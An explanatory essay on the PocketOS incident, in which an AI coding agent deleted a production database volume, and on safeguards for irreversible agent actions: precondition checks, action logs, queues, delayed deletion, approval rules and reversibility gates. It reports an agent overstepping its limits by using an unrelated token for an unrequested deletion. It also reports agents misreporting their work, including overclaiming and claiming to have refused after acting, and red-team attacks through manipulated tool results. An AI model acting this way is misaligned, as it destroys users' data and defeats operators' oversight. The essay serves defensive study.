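PocketOS founder Jer Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk that a running service uses, though nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

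The agent then sent Railway a single request containing this instruction:

`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

Railway deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

As with `rm -r build`, the text of the request doesn't determine its effect. The syntax is correct, the operation exists, and the ID doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production.

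Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so early reports describe three months of data as lost. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Railway later recovered the database with all the customer's data, according to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

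The two accounts still differ on the backups. According to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

Railway has since changed the request so that it deletes a volume only after 48 hours, and now delays deleting the backups too. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that deletions through Railway's website already had such a delay.

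### What the agent could have looked up

| Fact | Where to find it | What a check would have returned |
|---|---|---|
| Which environments used the volume | Railway's record of the volume | Production |
| Where the backups were | The list of backups and Railway's documentation | On the same volume, with the newest separate copy three months old |
| What the token allowed | The token's settings | Access to everything in the account |

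The decisive fact was which environments used the volume. Railway's website shows each volume on the card of the service that uses it, according to meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, so the company holds this information in a form that software can read. The published accounts don't establish whether staging also used the volume, but a check wouldn't have depended on this, because production's use of it was reason enough to block the deletion.

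The documentation also warned that the request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same request, and a Railway employee replied by quoting this warning. Looking up where each volume was in use would not have helped in that case, because both were attached to the same database service at the same directory. A useful check would have had to read something that differed between them, such as how much data each held.

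Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been more limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, some limited to one environment, and acknowledges that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. But most of these kinds restrict where a token works without restricting which operations it can perform there. If the domains belonged to production services, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

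### A precondition check

A precondition check looks up the facts that must hold before an action and refuses the action if any of them is false. For this deletion, it could be as short as this:

```
before deleting volume V for task T:
    record = read the provider's record of V
    if the record can't be read:                      refuse
    if any environment except T's uses V:             refuse
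    if there is no recent backup stored outside V:    refuse
    if the token was not issued for T:                refuse
    if the user has not approved deleting V:          ask the user
    allow
```

At PocketOS, the task was for staging, but production used the volume, so the check would have blocked the deletion. The backup and token conditions would each have blocked it too. The check also blocks a deletion if it can't read the record, because a mistaken deletion does far more harm than a delay.

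The check has to look up the facts itself instead of relying on the agent's description of them. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language-model verifier for customer-service agents, approved a booking change because the agent claimed that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

The check also has to cover every route to the action. The agent at PocketOS sent its request with `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests, so it bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website. A check on the provider's side would apply to any program that sent the request.

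*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested precondition checks in a simulated airline's customer service. The agent had the airline's rules in writing, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed request, much as Railway did. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent. The researchers added four small programs that read the database before each change and blocked requests that broke a rule. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. With the newer GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

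In one task, the simulated customer gave false information to get a cancellation the rules forbade. This could mislead the model but didn't change the booking record. Agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while no configuration without them did so in more than 1 run in 16.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 requests, all of them correctly. A check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so precondition checks need testing as much as agents do. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, extra checks brought no benefit. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stronger prompts or self-critique would have helped as much. If one of their checks crashed, the software let the request through, which is acceptable in a benchmark but would be a poor choice when the request is to delete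 a database.

### Why the written rules did not stop the agent

The agent at PocketOS already had written rules. In its later statement, it quoted one against guessing and another beginning "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Crane considers these consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The second rule, as quoted, covers only Git commands, so deleting a volume violated its purpose but not its wording. The rule against guessing did apply, but an agent can follow it only if it knows it is guessing. An agent that assumes the volume belongs to staging has no reason to look, whereas the precondition check reads the record every time.

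Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, compared how well agents judge a proposed action with how well they establish the facts it depends on. They tested five models, each with two harnesses. Eight of the ten combinations were right more than 90% of the time when shown a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. When agents had to gather the evidence and take a single action themselves, success rates ranged from 31% to 61%. In 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted, they did so too early, for example by refunding a charge before verifying that it was a duplicate. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

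The two kinds of task used different cases, but the gap remained when Lin and colleagues gave three combinations the same cases in both forms. Accuracy was at least 95% in the judgment form and at most 52% in the interactive one. In another experiment, they made a decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the runs. Explicitly warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

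An agent can even restate a rule and break it in the same response. In a poker example from *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its share of the pot at 42% and correctly restated a rule that called for a raise above about 22%, but then decided not to raise because it considered the hand marginal.

Skipped lookups are easy to overlook because the action often turns out to be permitted anyway. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined runs in a simulated shop that had ended correctly under two guards, and found that agents had made between 35% and 47% of their changes without first doing a lookup that the rules required. Agents may also report checks they never made. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long policy documents, describes an agent that listed its "strict" compliance case by case even though its work was wrong.

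Written rules do have some effect, especially when they call for a specific step. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before making changes in outside systems or to anything the user had not named. The share of tasks with unwanted side effects fell from 18.3% to 5.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.2% to 12.2% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4's task success also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%, at least partly because an agent that stops to ask has not finished the task. An instruction to list all intended changes first helped less, and an agent can fail to follow either one.

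### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this answer as the agent's admission of which safety rules it had ignored.

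Part of the statement can be checked against a log of the agent's tool calls, which would show whether it had looked up the volume. But "I guessed" is a claim about what caused the action, which can't be confirmed from a log. When the model wrote the statement, its context probably included the rules, its own actions and Crane's question. It could have produced much the same text if it had lost track of the rules during a long session, or if it had treated deleting a volume as an ordinary repair, so the statement is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

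Models readily accept blame when told they were wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a text's author by age, and the researcher then told them the correct answer and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the models reached their answers.

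Without such a disclosure, models tend to defend the action. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models had to explain demonstrably wrong actions by another program. They justified the actions in 80% to 95% of cases, for instance by describing a mistake as caution about costs. The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the disclosure, but together they suggest that a model's explanation depends heavily on what it has been told about the outcome.

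*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' self-explanations help, on average, to predict what they will do in related cases, although about 7% of frontier models' explanations misled every predictor. An investigator can therefore use a confession as a source of hypotheses, but needs other evidence to test them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the PocketOS incident from public reports, lists records that would strengthen the account, including prompts, the agent's plans, tool calls, credentials and a timeline.

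### Inspecting the result

Listing the production volumes before and after the agent's request would have shown immediately that one was missing. This check would not have prevented the deletion, but Railway now delays deletions, so a quick alert gives someone time to cancel them.

A tool's report of success can be wrong as well. meirelon describes deleting a Railway volume, receiving confirmation, and then finding the volume still there. The cause is unclear. A delayed deletion might look like a failed one for two days, so anyone checking the volume has to know what state to expect and when.

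Agents' inaccurate reports about their own work are a common problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which such reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) introduced VERA, a system that tries to induce agents to cause harm in sandboxes and then checks whether they did. VERA keeps the conversation, a log of tool calls and the final state of the environment. Software between the agent and its tools records the log, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

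For each scenario, a small program judges the outcome from the environment's state wherever possible, because an agent may make a harmful request and then claim it refused, and a logged request may have failed. If the state isn't enough to decide, the program uses the tool log. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves cause the harm, such as when the agent reveals a password. Across four agent products, attacks through user messages succeeded in 90.6% of runs, and attacks that also manipulated tool results succeeded in 93.9%.

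Feng and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of evidence contributes. Setia and colleagues compared a state judge with a record judge and found that the difference depended heavily on the environment. In a web browser, the state judge caught 95% of the harms and the record judge 23%. On general computer tasks, the record judge did slightly better, at 67% against 64%. The effect of a shell command is usually clear from its text, but a click has no such description.

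More evidence doesn't help if the judge fails to apply the rule to it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model judge the full transcript of each run and the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program detected. When also given the servers' logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. These violations were visible in the tool calls, and the program found them by comparing the calls with a list of forbidden actions. The paper therefore recommends using software to check any rule it can check exactly, instead of having a model read the evidence.

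### What inspection cannot reveal

Inspecting a system after an agent has acted can miss a deletion if nobody recorded the earlier state. In one case from Setia and colleagues, the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, it inspected the system before a keylogger had taken effect.

Reading the state also doesn't show what the owner wants, as in the earlier case of the colleague who still needed files from `build`. The last condition in the precondition check therefore requires the user's approval. The request for approval should include what the check found, because a person who sees only `3d2c42fb-...` can't tell what it refers to any better than the agent could.

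Some of the relevant data may be in systems that the agent can't read. At PocketOS, a check would have found no recent backup outside the volume, because customers couldn't see Railway's disaster backups. That error would have been harmless, since it only added a reason to refuse the deletion. Missing information was a bigger problem after Crane restored the three-month-old backup. Customers who had joined after the backup was made were no longer in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. An inspection of the database alone could have found every table intact, and only a comparison with Stripe's records would have revealed people paying for accounts that no longer existed.

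## Payments and messages: effects that cannot be rehearsed or undone

When PocketOS restored an old backup, its database reverted to its state three months earlier, but the charges in Stripe remained. Something similar can happen when an operator rewinds an agent that has already paid someone. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and sometimes its files, so that it can return to an earlier point after a crash or a mistake, but a checkpoint covers only what the agent's own software holds.

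*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause a double payment. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent completes the transfer, then crashes when another service returns a malformed response. Its software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored conversation includes the request to pay Bob but no record of the transfer, so the agent sends another $500. The failure is silent because both requests are valid and the bank reports success each time.

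### Why the bank accepts the second payment

Ordinary payment software also crashes and retries. To make retries safe, it gives each payment a unique reference and reuses it when it tries again. If the bank has already processed a payment with that reference, it returns the earlier result and moves no more money.

In the example, the agent made up the reference itself. After the restore it makes up a different one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. Turning off random sampling doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the graphics chips can still change what the model writes. Software could compute the reference from the contents of the request, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regenerated request may differ in content and form. If the payment note changes from "Invoice 17" to "invoice no. 17", a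 reference computed from it changes too.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without. The test is small, but a more capable model might make the same mistake, because nothing in the restored conversation indicates that Bob has been paid.

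A survey of 12 common agent frameworks found reports of related problems in all of them, at least 45 in total. CrewAI users reported emails that were sent twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding cannot undo external effects. Some of the reports involve duplicate tool calls that happened without a restore, but none of the frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once. A malicious user or service can also exploit restores to repeat payments or reuse approvals.

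### Replaying the recorded result

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is a log that survives the restore. Software between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call and its result. After a restore, a language model compares every new call with the log, and the software handles it in one of three ways:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the software returns the recorded result without contacting the bank.
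- If the call differs in substance, for instance in the recipient, the software blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the call reuses an approval that the agent has already spent, the software informs the agent before it makes the call.

This system has not yet been built or tested, so its error rates are unknown. Telling a new payment from a retry could be difficult. If the user owes Bob $500 for each of two invoices, the second payment is legitimate but looks much like a retry of the first.

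State inspection can help here. Before paying again, the software can read the account's recent transactions, and before resending a message, it can search the sent mail folder. A transfer that the bank is still processing may not be listed yet, so finding no transaction shortly after a crash is weak evidence that no payment was sent.

### What a rollback restores

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores an agent's conversation and working files together. The agent chooses when and how far to go back, and keeps a summary of the abandoned attempt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed more engineering tasks with this system than by continuing from the current state or starting again.

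The system takes the steps before the chosen checkpoint from its records instead of rerunning them, so it doesn't repeat a payment made before that point. It cannot reverse a payment made after the checkpoint, and the agent may pay again unless its summary includes the first payment.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring that agent's state would have left the new account name and the misdirected message in place.

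Undoing an attempt may not fully restore even the agent's own state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the data left in the model server's cache after an agent abandons an attempt. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt.

Fully restoring an earlier state can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, changed the file again on behalf of another person, and then restored the original. The restoration erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the earlier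 state exactly, but also deleted a row that somebody had since added.

Researchers have studied recovery less than memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability.

### Rehearsing and undoing

An operator deciding how to check an action can ask whether a copy of the environment would accurately show the action's effects, and whether anyone could reverse them.

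| | The operator can undo it | The operator cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy shows the effect faithfully** | Editing a file after saving the old version | Deleting a folder that has no backup |
| **A copy does not show the effect** | Booking a hotel room with free cancellation | Emailing a customer, or paying a new supplier |

Sandbox checks are most valuable for actions that can be rehearsed but not undone, because the operator can find a mistake in the copy before making it for real. When an action can be undone but not rehearsed, the operator can go ahead and cancel it if something turns out to be wrong. Neither approach works for actions that can't be rehearsed or undone.

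An agent can still test an email in a sandbox by sending it to a test mailbox, where software confirms that the address is well formed, the attachment opens and no placeholder such as "Dear [name]" remains. But the test can't show what the recipient will do after reading the email, which is the effect that matters. Suppose a user wants a lower price from a supplier, and the agent writes that the company is ending the contract. The test mailbox accepts the message, but the real supplier may offer a discount or sell the reserved stock to someone else. A language model can play the supplier, but its reply is a prediction made without information about the real supplier's plans and finances.

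A payment company's test system can confirm that the amount, currency and format are correct, and that the agent's software copes with a declined card. But because the recipient in the test is fictitious, the test can't show whether the account number belongs to the intended supplier, whether the supplier's bank will accept the transfer, or whether the goods will arrive.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it, even if the sender can delete it from the server.

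### Holding actions in a queue

Software can delay an external action while the agent works on everything else. *Agentic Transaction*, by Sun, Wang and Li (2026), applies to agents the database principle that effects should become visible only after the whole unit of work has passed its checks.

*Cordon*, which keeps an agent's file changes in a shadow copy, holds messages and other outgoing requests in a queue. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and writes a message to the team. Each step is reasonable by itself. Because *Cordon* holds the message until the end, it can trace the text back to the logs and stop the key from leaking.

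The developers tested *Cordon* on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful effect in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing products, such as filters on outgoing text, prevented 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. *Cordon* stopped all 45. The developers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that *Cordon* addresses, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with *Cordon* as without it.

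In tests where a fixed policy approved every held action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. A person reading each request would probably take longer. Local rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. A standard reset with the version-control program Git left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could not resume work in any trial.

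A queue doesn't help when the agent needs an action's result before it can continue. If the agent must ask a supplier for a price before filling in an order, holding the question stops the task. Held actions can also become outdated, for example when a fare rises while the booking waits. The queue must also release each action eventually. If *Cordon* crashes during a release and can't determine whether the action went out, it doesn't resend the action and leaves the case for review. This avoids a double payment, but the supplier may remain unpaid until someone reviews the case.

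### Delaying the permanent effect

Railway now waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume, and a bank customer can schedule a transfer for the next day. The agent receives an immediate answer and can continue, while the operator has time to cancel. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only a change in the tools, not a better model, can remove the burden of reversing an action. Delayed deletion is one such change, because without the delay the request would be irreversible.

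The delay is useful only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the deleted data is for a monthly report, 48 hours may pass before anyone misses it. Even a short delay can make an urgent message or payment arrive too late.

### Refunds and other compensating actions

A compensating action makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, if an agent pays someone twice, it can request a refund. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further step leads to a result the user accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost known beforehand. They classified 18 of 536 tools as compensable.

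Refunds often fall short of that standard. Bob may refuse or may have spent the money, and the bank may keep a fee. If the second transfer emptied the user's account, the rent payment may have failed, and a refund doesn't repair the relationship with the landlord. The usual compensation for a message is a correction, which the recipient reads with the original still in mind. An agent that crashes after requesting a refund can request it twice, so compensating actions need the same protection against retries as payments.

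### Small trial steps

An operator can have the agent send $1 before it sends $500, or email 20 customers before it emails 10,000. Such a trial involves the real bank and real customers, unlike a run on a test system. It can't be undone, but a mistake in it does less harm than one in the full payment or mailing.

A small trial can also miss a problem. The $1 transfer shows that the account exists and accepts money, but it doesn't show that the account belongs to Bob unless he confirms through another channel that the dollar arrived. If one customer in a hundred would be seriously offended by the emails, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of the 20 recipients in the trial would be. The remaining 9,980 emails would then seriously offend about 100 people.

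### Human approval

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often an approval rule would interrupt people. They counted the actions that would have required approval under each rule in recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two benchmarks. For 29 runs in which an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded, they also checked whether the rule would have required approval before the action that served the attack.

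| When the software asks | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attacks with a request beforehand (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Actions that are hard to reverse, including possible data leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

Sorting actions by reversibility therefore did not save people any work. The rule in the last row would have required a person's approval at least once in 651 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded (85%). It caught 11 more attacks than the second rule because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data. Without that treatment, it caught 18 attacks. The study replayed old runs, so it can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

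People who receive many approval requests may start to approve them by habit, and even a careful reader can be persuaded by a plausible argument, as Grigorev was before the deletion at DataTalks.Club. An agent may also carry out one approved action several times when it retries, delegates or resumes after a crash, according to Shah and Kathrotia. They recommend that the software count how often the agent has used each approval and keep the count outside the prompt, where a restore can't reset it.

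An instruction such as "ask me before you pay anyone" also needs to be stored outside the prompt. When a conversation grows too long, agent software usually replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit the instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries preserved on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

### Judging intent before a critical step

If people can't review every payment, a language model can select the ones they should see. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, built an early system of this kind, called InferAct. People first listed the critical actions in each environment, such as clicking "Buy Now" in a simulated shop. When the agent was about to take one, InferAct worked in three steps:

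1. A language model read the agent's actions and their results and inferred what task the agent seemed to be doing.
2. The model compared the inferred task with the user's request and judged whether completing the one would also fulfill the other.
3. If not, the software alerted the user, who could stop the action and give the agent feedback.

In one case, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades and the agent selected custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the mismatch, which other prompts had missed. A sandbox would have processed this purchase without an error, so the useful check was comparing the agent's selection with the request.

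With GPT-4 Turbo, InferAct flagged 98.9% of the wrong purchases, compared with 39.6% when the researchers simply asked the model whether the agent's work was correct. InferAct's alerts were right 67.2% of the time, but an alert before every purchase would have been right about as often, because the agent bought the right product in only 30% of the tasks. The published percentages imply that InferAct also flagged nearly all the correct purchases.

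Fang and colleagues also added up the prices of the wrong products that each method let through, counting only purchases above $60. The total was $5,646.80 for the direct question and $228 for InferAct, or $170 when InferAct's prompt mentioned the risk. These totals leave out the time users would spend on false alarms. In another set of results, which counts missed errors and false alarms together, a version of InferAct that gave probabilities made 98 errors. The version that answered true or false made 117, the same as the direct question.

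Current models would probably make the comparison more accurately than these old ones, but they would still have only the request and the agent's transcript to work from. If the request names the wrong Bob, a transfer to him would still match it.

### Judging which actions are irreversible

InferAct relied on people to list the critical actions. An agent with hundreds of tools needs a longer list, and Waghmare and Sufi's attempt to write one shows how uncertain the labels are. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, with help from AI, and rated 115 of them irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model suggested. Of his 148 final ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious.

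This was not an independent test, and the 51% agreement does not measure the accuracy of either set of labels. Some disagreements were about whether it counts if an outsider happens to see a change, and others were about who would have to carry out the recovery. Some of the AI model's suggestions were plainly wrong. For example, it rated a tool for searching a web page as having no effect because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

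The tool makers' own labels could not replace Waghmare and Sufi's list. MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one on their list.

An operator can test in advance whether some local actions can be undone, but no such test exists for an email that a stranger has read. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Whether closing a tab is reversible therefore depends on the page and the browser, and a model that knows only the tool's name can't determine this.

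Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compared written rules about reversibility with a model's judgment. For each tool, a person had described how to reverse its effect and given that route a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scored close to 1, a reversal with a fee scored less, and an irreversible effect scored 0. A sequence of actions received the score of its weakest step:

score of the sequence = min(score of step 1, …, score of step *n*).

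If a booking could be reversed perfectly (1.0) but a later payment could be reversed only at a loss (0.7), the sequence scored 0.7. The gate blocked any sequence that scored below 0.8. The alternative was a two-stage critic adapted from InferAct.

Both gates, the written rules and the critic, were tested with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The written rules raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and the critic raised it in 9. For the airline, the rules did better than the critic with all six models. But the two strongest agents did worse with either gate than with none. In the shop, the rules cut the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.38 to 0.17. A likely reason is that customers often want an irreversible change, such as a cancellation, and a gate that refuses it makes the agent fail.

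The task score doesn't measure how much harm either gate prevented or distinguish good judgment about reversibility from simple caution. The written rules also don't establish whether the customer wants the irreversible action, and an agent can know that an action is permanent without knowing whether it is right.

### Deciding when to ask

An agent could ask the user whenever it is unsure. Let *q* be the probability that an action is correct, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user always catches the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

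(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

If a $500 transfer has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected loss is $5. If asking the user would take $2 worth of their time, the agent should ask. At 99.9%, the expected loss is 50 cents, and the agent should go ahead. The decision depends on a small difference in this probability, and for a payment to a stranger the agent has no test result or simulation to calculate it from. It has to estimate the probability from the same text that led it to propose the transfer. If it has confused two people named Bob, it may be sure the payment is correct and not ask.

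Agents sometimes act despite having seen a reason to hesitate. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one record. In one condition, in 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

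An agent's failure to ask is also hard to notice from outside. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) says that agents' failures are difficult to manage partly because the decision to proceed is invisible. A request for help appears on the user's screen, but when an agent proceeds without asking, the only sign is the action itself.

An operator can take part of this decision away from the agent by setting rules based on facts that software can look up. For example, the software could require approval for payments that exceed $200 or go to someone the user has never paid before. Such rules work even when the agent is confidently wrong, but they cover only the mistakes that their author foresaw. A rule about new recipients would stop a first transfer to the wrong Bob, but not a second transfer to the right Bob after a restore, because the user has already paid him.
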